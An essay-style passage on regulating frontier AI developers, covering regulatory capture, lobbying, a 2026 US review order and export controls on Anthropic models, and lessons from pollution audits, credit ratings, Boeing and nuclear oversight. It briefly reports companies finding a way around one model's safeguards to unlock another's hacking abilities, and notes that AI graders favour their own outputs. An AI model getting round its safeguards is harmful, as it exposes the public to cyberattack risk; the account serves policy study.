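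Studies of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees, have had mixed results. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on accounting fraud cases. Those who later joined private law firms had on average been tougher on defendants than the others, judging by the damages they won and how often they named chief executives. Lawyers courting future employers might be expected to go easier on defendants, but they can also show their skill by winning cases. However, the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

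Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms they might have wanted to join, and the patents they granted were of lower quality.

The difference may depend on who hires the regulators later. A securities lawyer can impress dozens of law firms by being tough on a company that will never employ the lawyer. Someone who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous has perhaps five or six very well-paying potential employers, all of them the companies under review. That person's incentives look closer to those at the patent office. Still, a developer that wants its own safety work to survive outside scrutiny has reason to hire the toughest examiner it has met.

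### How AI companies try to shape policy

In 2024, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influenced AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems politicians work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the influence of company money on academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. They worried less that large companies would use strict rules to shut out small ones. The interviews covered which channels the experts had noticed and did not measure how well any of them works.

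Companies have spent much more since then. In federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying, and Meta about $26 million. Election spending soon far exceeded that. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter rules. It soon targeted Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group.

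These sums are small compared with what is at stake. If $125 million prevented one rule that would have cost the donors $2 billion by delaying a model, they would save sixteen times what they spent. The spending shows that companies intend to influence policy, which is one of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements. It is much harder to establish whether the spending changed any particular rule.

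AI developers want different things from regulation, so a regulator has no single "industry interest" to serve. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI wants uniform federal standards to replace state laws. Anthropic wants mandatory tests and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. Google has proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Rivals can expose each other's self-serving arguments, which should make capture by the whole industry less likely, although a regulator could still favour one company.

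### Hiring, buying and racing

A government needs skilled staff to question anyone's account of a model. US civil servants' salaries are normally capped at a little under $200,000 a year, while an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that, largely in shares. Some people take the lower salary out of conviction or for the chance to see every company's models, but a regulator can't count on finding enough of them. The June 2026 executive order on AI directed officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists, but it relied on existing budgets. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves it unclear who will pay for some of the new work and which agencies have the resources to do it.

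Governments also want to use these models. Three days after signing the order, President Donald Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An official judging whether a model is safe may therefore face pressure from colleagues who need it soon.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government customer can oppose a safety limit. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, worried that the military would come to rely on a model and then find its use blocked in an emergency. His concern is serious because a private company that can veto military operations has power that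 voters never gave it.

In February, Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Other companies could draw conclusions from the government's actions well before the courts ruled. OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

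Competition with other countries can also push a regulator to loosen restrictions on AI or to tighten them. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists "global AI dominance" among its aims, which is a reason not to hold American models back. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that the restrictions that followed could give Chinese competitors a victory. But an official who wants to stay ahead of China may also set very strict limits on who can use a strong hacking tool, to keep it out of Chinese hands. Neither approach necessarily protects bystanders from accidents.

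### A voluntary test with a threat behind it

The June order called for a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The order does not address the risk that a model might help someone make a pathogen, and expressly bars using this section to create a mandatory licence.

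The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the purpose as protecting critical infrastructure while keeping America ahead in AI. The timing supports the infrastructure purpose. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with very strong hacking abilities, and a few weeks' head start would let defenders fix weaknesses before criminals could find them.

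Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, nevertheless calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and sets out the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but once the government had forced one company to withdraw its models, no other company could safely treat a request as optional. People who rarely agree with that think tank have reached the same view. When Trump signed the order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued that it really set up involuntary preapproval. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer described the events of June as proof.

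On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a limited group access to Mythos 5, the more powerful cybersecurity model on which Fable 5 is based. Three days later, the company was ordered to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it shut down both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of what had gone wrong. The government's account comes mainly from unnamed officials in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and Anthropic's from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and a person close to the company.

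| | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Amazon and five other companies found a way around Fable's safeguards that opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities | The technique found a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find too |
| The company's response | It brushed off the first warnings and didn't take requests for a fix seriously | It never refused to fix anything, and officials asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without giving details |
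| The remedy | Anthropic could have avoided the controls by cooperating more | The same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry |

Outsiders can't settle this, because the government didn't publish the order or the evidence. If the officials were right about the flaw, acting within three days of the release was what a safety regulator should do. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Amazon's incentives were also mixed, because it sells its own AI models but owns part of Anthropic. A false alarm would have hurt a competitor but also cost Amazon money.

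The legal basis is uncertain too. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials most likely relied on a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often uses these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to bar all foreigners everywhere from a commercial AI model.

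The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later weakens some observers' suspicion that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. At the government's request, OpenAI initially offered its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group whose members it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default", and waited until 8 July for what Axios described as a green light for a broad launch. But the cases don't prove equal treatment, because OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order after its own.

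The Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments by then. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). "Alignment" could mean that Anthropic had fixed a security flaw, or something much broader. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about this kind of bargaining because officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety when only the government stands between a company and its revenue.

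### Rules that only participants can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and went over it with companies at the White House three days later, but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Fortune (2026) noted that nobody else knew which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Yicai reported that no single agency or official was in charge.

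Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the review rules secret gives established companies an advantage. A start-up can't design a model to meet rules it hasn't seen, or tell its investors how long a review will take.

The framework also left out open-weight models, at least for now. Nvidia's staff joined the White House meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. This contact looks like influence, but it falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Nobody outside has seen earlier drafts, so there is no evidence that the exemption came after the meeting. Officials may have decided that a 30-day preview makes little sense for models that anyone can download afterwards, or that Chinese open models would replace American ones.

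On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see the documents. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group accepts that advanced models need rigorous tests, but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and to whom, without oversight from Congress. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but officials still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

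Officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the government's reasons. Officials said that releasing the seven-page framework could cause "grave damage to national security". They said they withheld 28 messages about trusted partners because the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. They also withheld a draft order that discusses legal authority, saying it contained privileged advice.

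Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A published threshold might help a developer tune a model to score just below it, and a list of organisations with early access to a hacking tool would help attackers choose targets. These reasons don't obviously justify keeping secret the government's legal authority, the steps a company must take or how it can appeal. Conner imagines an administration naming one political party's national committee, but not the other's, as a trusted partner before an election, or holding back a model while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present rules the public would have no reliable way of finding out if it did.

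None of this fits Stigler's theory very well. The largest developers got an inside view of the rules, but two of them also had products withdrawn or restricted against their wishes. The more immediate danger is that people in office might use safety powers to reward or punish particular companies. A developer that fears this may put more effort into staying in favour with them than into fixing its models.

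### Protecting a regulator from both

Fixed terms make it harder to punish an official for an unwelcome decision, but only if the courts will enforce them. The president can at any time replace the NSA director, who decides which AI models the June order covers, and Trump dismissed a director in April 2025. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, but Trump also dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, two months later, with four years of the term left.

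Commerce would have helped everyone by publishing its reasons in June. It could have described the type of flaw, the standard Fable had failed and what Anthropic had to do, and put technical details in a classified annex. Other developers could then have checked their own models for the same weakness. Publishing reasons also makes favouritism more awkward, because a rival can point to an earlier decision and ask for the same treatment. Anthropic was harmed by the lack of such a process, but it still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

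Court review is a strong protection in theory, but it is slow. Just Security argued in June that courts would immediately stop a mandatory permit system that lacked a basis in statute. But someone has to sue first, and a company that needs approval for its next model has good reason not to. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, while the Pentagon case took six months to produce a ruling and continued afterward. A law could require a judge to review any halt within days. American courts imposed a similar rule in the 1960s, when they required film censors to go to court quickly and carry the burden of proof. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, should include free-speech protections whether or not the weights legally count as speech.

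A regulator could fund itself through a compulsory levy on every frontier developer, at a rate set in law for several years. An angry legislature or unhappy company could not then easily cut its budget, and the regulator would not owe anyone a quick decision in return for the money. It could use part of the levy to pay specialists above the usual civil service scale. Banning staff from working for a regulated company for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it might also put off the best candidates, who know that only a few other employers need their skills. A narrower rule could stop officials from handling cases involving any company with which they are discussing a job.

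These protections can also shield a bad regulator. An official with a fixed term, guaranteed funding and a friendly relationship with the industry would be hard to remove, and the industry could get lenient decisions without bribes or threats. Conner's answer is to let Congress override decisions to restrict a model. That would correct a regulator that was too strict but not one that was too lenient, because Congress would have no restriction to override.

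## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A private auditor doesn't depend on a legislature for its budget, and it normally owns no shares in the company it checks. But if the company hires and pays the auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor has a reason to please the company. An auditor that reports a serious problem may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Even without bribery, companies can shop around for a favourable report, and auditors can attract business by becoming known for leniency.

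In most outside auditing, including the audit of company accounts, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. It is usually hard to tell how much harm this does, because nobody compares the auditor's report with the truth. Economists were able to make that comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors were measuring factory pollution and a second team could measure it again.

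### 473 factories in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered certain highly polluting plants to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the scheme let a firm audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) on average for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

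In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half to the new system for two years, starting in 2009.

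| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Did anyone repeat the measurements? | Only at the end, for research | Yes, for a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, from the second year |

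Engineering colleges that never audited these plants took the repeat measurements, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which left average pay unchanged.

Near the end, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had put 73% of readings just under the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. A reading just under the limit kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

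Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system than at the comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution.

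The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants were also the most likely to face serious penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a serious penalty.

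### Which change made the difference?

The experiment doesn't show whether auditors became more honest because of who chose them, where their pay came from or the repeat measurements, since every plant in the new system got all three changes. With only 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues couldn't test each change separately. People who cite the experiment as proof that companies shouldn't pay their auditors are overstating its findings.

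The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. That suggests the bonus made reports more accurate, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. Higher pay alone probably didn't do much, since audit firms working under both systems had the extra income but still reported less honestly at the plants that had hired them directly.

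There are good theoretical reasons to keep the parts together. If a central fund pays but plants still choose, they can pick a lenient auditor. If someone else chooses but nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can pay its auditor on the side. And an auditor who earns more but faces no checks can take the higher pay and still invent readings.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and very tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warned that the effect could weaken over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

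In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the match. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they can't choose the auditor. This may be enough to remove most of the conflict of interest, although the experiment tested a version in which a central fund paid.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require auditors to be assigned at random and leave fees to later guidelines. Another passage refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. It is unclear how a company can assign an audit if the auditor must be chosen at random.

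### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare both agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

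While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay large fees or had the most to gain from a better rating.

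The higher ratings may reflect better information rather than bias, because a company that pays for a rating has a contract with the agency and may share more private information with it. Later research on the same two switches found that issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default. Ratings are harder to check than the Gujarat readings, where a second measurement could show whether the lower readings were false. Researchers have to wait to see which bond issuers default, and most don't, whatever their quality.

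Agencies' ratings before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 are harder to defend. Banks bundled mortgages and other debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in layers, with the safest layer first in line for repayment. The more of a CDO an agency rated AAA, its highest grade, the more the bank could sell as nearly free of risk.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its main model supported. In a 2009 draft, they put the average addition at 12.1 percentage points of the whole product. Where the model supported the smallest AAA layers, they averaged about 43% of the product, but the agency allowed 69%. Neither the managers' experience nor features such as insurance explained the additions.

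If analysts had good reasons to overrule a crude model, their changes should have made the ratings more accurate, but products with larger additions later suffered worse downgrades. Because issuers paid for all of these ratings, the study has no investor-paid ratings for comparison and can't show how much of the inflation came from issuers paying.

Competition probably made things worse. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies raised ratings beyond their models' results when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. The three largest agencies doubled their combined annual revenue to over $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Moody's employees later testified that the company encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share after it went public. A checker can therefore face pressure from its shareholders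 as well as from its clients.

Making investors pay again wouldn't necessarily produce neutral ratings, because investors who own a bond want it rated highly, while those betting against it want a low rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that investor-paid raters leaned towards their clients' positions, but less so when the company being rated had more sophisticated investors. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank reform law, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, did little to change the issuer-pays model.

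### A public overseer for auditors

American lawmakers had dealt with a similar problem in company accounts a few years earlier. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen could have lost both sources of income by challenging Enron's accounts.

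The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying for their own audits but gave a committee of independent directors, rather than executives, the job of hiring and supervising the auditor. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. Before that, the profession had largely policed itself. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

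The board began inspecting different auditors at different times, which let researchers compare companies already affected with those not yet affected. *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once the inspection regime reached a company's auditor, as they should if investors trust the figures more. This study also has a conflict of interest. Leuz (2015) discloses in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that he and one of his two co-authors held positions at the board.

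*Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) examined the board's inspections abroad and found the benefits described in its title.

These studies measure what investors believed, so they don't show that the accounts became more accurate. Inspections could have reassured investors without improving the accounts much. Investors lose money when they trust bad figures, so their reaction is some evidence that the accounts improved, but it is weaker evidence than a second set of readings from the same chimney.

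### When do paid auditors stay honest?

An auditor paid by the company it audits can still have strong reasons to tell the truth. For example, a hypothetical auditor with five equally valuable clients would lose one by reporting a serious problem there, but would lose all five if it hid the problem and someone found out. Honesty is therefore better for business whenever the chance of exposure is above 20%. With 100 clients, the threshold falls to 1%, because exposure would lose the auditor all 100.

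This is the usual argument for trusting large accounting firms, and Andersen shows where it can fail. The firm had thousands of clients, but the partners who handled Enron's audit depended heavily on Enron, so their careers were closer to the five-client case, or even a one-client case. The scandal destroyed Andersen, which may have taught other firms to be more careful, but the risk of being destroyed didn't make Andersen protect Enron's investors.

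There is some evidence that auditors benefit from a reputation for accuracy, even in Gujarat's very poor audit market. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that had been chosen and paid by the plants they audited. Fifteen had reported too little pollution on average, though for eight of these the shortfall could have been due to chance. The other two showed no sign of bias. Audit fees were an estimated 12% higher for auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy than for those at the 25th, but with so few auditors this difference could easily be due to chance.

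Clean plants may have been willing to pay more for a good auditor because the regulator trusted its reports. Plants with more accurate auditors received fewer costly penalties, even after the researchers controlled for the pollution the regulator had previously found at each plant. The head of the pollution board said the board could tell good auditors from bad ones. A reputation for accuracy could help auditors there because the people reading their reports knew who was reliable, and because some plants had no excess pollution to hide.

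Liability can help in the same way if victims can prove that an auditor was careless. Investors can sue accounting firms over bad audits, and some have won large settlements. Rating agencies had more protection before the crisis, because American courts often treated ratings as opinions covered by free-speech law.

The effect of repeat business is less clear, because it gives an auditor a reason to keep a client happy but also lets the auditor learn where to look over the years. Duflo and colleagues suggest that when a client's books take a long time to understand, an outside body could assign auditors for several years at a time.

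### Rare failures, disputed tests and few auditors

AI evaluators have few possible clients, and their bad evaluations are unlikely to be exposed. If only five developers buy their services, the threshold in the invented example is 20%. Suppose only a disaster would expose a bad evaluation, and the chance of one is 5%. An evaluator that hides a problem then loses a quarter of a client on average, whereas one that reports it loses a whole client. The repeat measurements in Gujarat addressed this weakness because they could expose a bad audit without a catastrophe.

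Repeating an AI evaluation would be harder than repeating the measurements in Gujarat, where the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors and everyone agreed what a milligram of dust was. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems made from several connected parts, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Over half of the documents it covered didn't specify who the auditor should be. An accuracy bonus also needs an accepted right answer, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

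A second team can check some claims more easily than others. It could rerun a published test, look for missing logs or confirm that customers got the same safeguards that were tested. Someone could also hide a known flaw in a model to see whether the evaluator finds and reports it. That would test the evaluator's skill and honesty without requiring agreement on how dangerous the original model was.

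Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked on the sample in the first year. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding experts with financial ties to developers could leave too few people for frontier AI audits. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer under audit and require everyone else involved to disclose any they hold. They also recommend waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on the other services an auditor can sell. These measures closely resemble the accounting reforms and would still let a developer choose its own auditor.

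Evaluators may depend on developers more for access than for money. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer's permission to test the next model. If the developer can quietly refuse after a critical report, it has much the same power over the evaluator as a paying client would. Having a pooled fund or an insurer pay for evaluations would not solve this problem unless someone other than the developer also controlled access.

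Companies can also choose among results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest that testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points. A leaderboard can therefore mislead people without falsifying anything if it lets a company see many scores and publish the best one. Requiring developers to register every test before it starts, and to disclose all the results at least to the auditor, would make this harder.

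Evaluators increasingly use AI models for parts of their work, which creates a dependence that financial rules don't cover. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that an auditing agent may run on the audited company's computers or belong to the same model family as the system it is checking. Models tend to rate their own outputs above others, and similar models tend to make the same mistakes. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer could still miss a dangerous answer because it used that developer's model for grading.

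## How do other dangerous industries combine internal and external checks?

Aircraft makers, nuclear plants and large banks do much of their own safety checking, because no government could hire enough experts to repeat it all. Each industry also has a public regulator that can step in. In the United States, the three industries' arrangements differ mainly in whom the internal checkers answer to and what happens after they find a problem.

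| | Who does the detailed checking? | Who sees the results? | Who can stop operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | Mostly the manufacturer's employees, some of whom approve work on the FAA's behalf | The manufacturer, and the FAA for the parts it reviews | The FAA, by refusing a certificate or grounding the fleet |
| Nuclear power | Plant staff, visiting teams from other plants, and NRC inspectors | Plant executives get the peer reviews, which the NRC can read; the NRC publishes most of its own inspection reports | The plant's operator or the NRC |
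| Large banks | The bank's risk staff, and supervisors who work inside the bank | The bank and its supervisors, in confidence | Supervisors can restrict the bank's business, and the agency that chartered it can close it |

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

For decades the FAA has let some of a manufacturer's engineers approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, one team designs and tests a part, then another employee, called an authorised representative, decides whether the results meet the FAA's rules and signs the approval for the agency. The FAA keeps some of the work for itself and issues the final certificate.

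The FAA used to appoint these engineers and deal with them directly. In 2009, Boeing adopted a system in which it chose and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off on two nearly new aircraft, and the pilots couldn't overcome it. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

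The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several occasions when authorised representatives knew something important and didn't tell the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff decided, with an authorised representative's agreement, to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and pilot training.

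Boeing later made the software about four times as powerful. The FAA officials who let the company leave the software out of the pilots' manual didn't know about the change. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator time.

Authorised representatives could have told the FAA all this, but their pay and promotion depended on Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

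The FAA also made mistakes. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the project but 79 of 91 by November 2016. The House Transportation Committee also heard from FAA specialists whose managers had overruled them at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing.

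The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* records that Republican members called it partisan. But both parties supported the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the reform that Congress passed that December.

The law kept delegation but made the delegates depend less on their employers and more on the FAA. The FAA must now approve each new authorised representative at the large manufacturers and assign its own safety advisers to work with them. Managers who interfere with the representatives face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems like MCAS. The FAA also can't delegate approval of a critical new design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, such as the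 assumption that they would respond to MCAS within four seconds.

In 2024 an expert panel required by law found that Boeing had made it harder, but not impossible, to retaliate against employees who do safety work on the FAA's behalf. Managers could still affect their salaries and layoff rankings. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final checks on individual new aircraft, which the agency had taken over for the MAX in 2019. FAA inspectors and Boeing staff did the checks in alternate weeks, which should let the agency compare what each group finds.

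Delegation can work. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person, and those airlines flew thousands of aircraft that manufacturers' own engineers had helped to approve. The problem with the MAX was a new feature that Boeing had played down and that depended on a guess about human behaviour.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

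In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check one another. No law created it or requires anyone to join. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch people work, interview them and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant and reports its findings to the company's chief executive. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how one another's plants scored. A poor grade can also be expensive, because insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what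 to charge. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The NRC bases inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO looks for excellence, while the NRC checks that a plant meets the legal minimum. The US government's watchdog, the GAO, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the industry didn't set it up to replace the NRC.

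The public doesn't see INPO's reviews. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold some reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, reasoning that INPO would otherwise stop sharing them. Secrecy probably makes plant managers more candid, but outsiders have to trust that INPO is strict.

### Why rivals care about the worst plant

The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains the industry's unusual commitment by saying that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act makes part of this effect financial. Each reactor has its own insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

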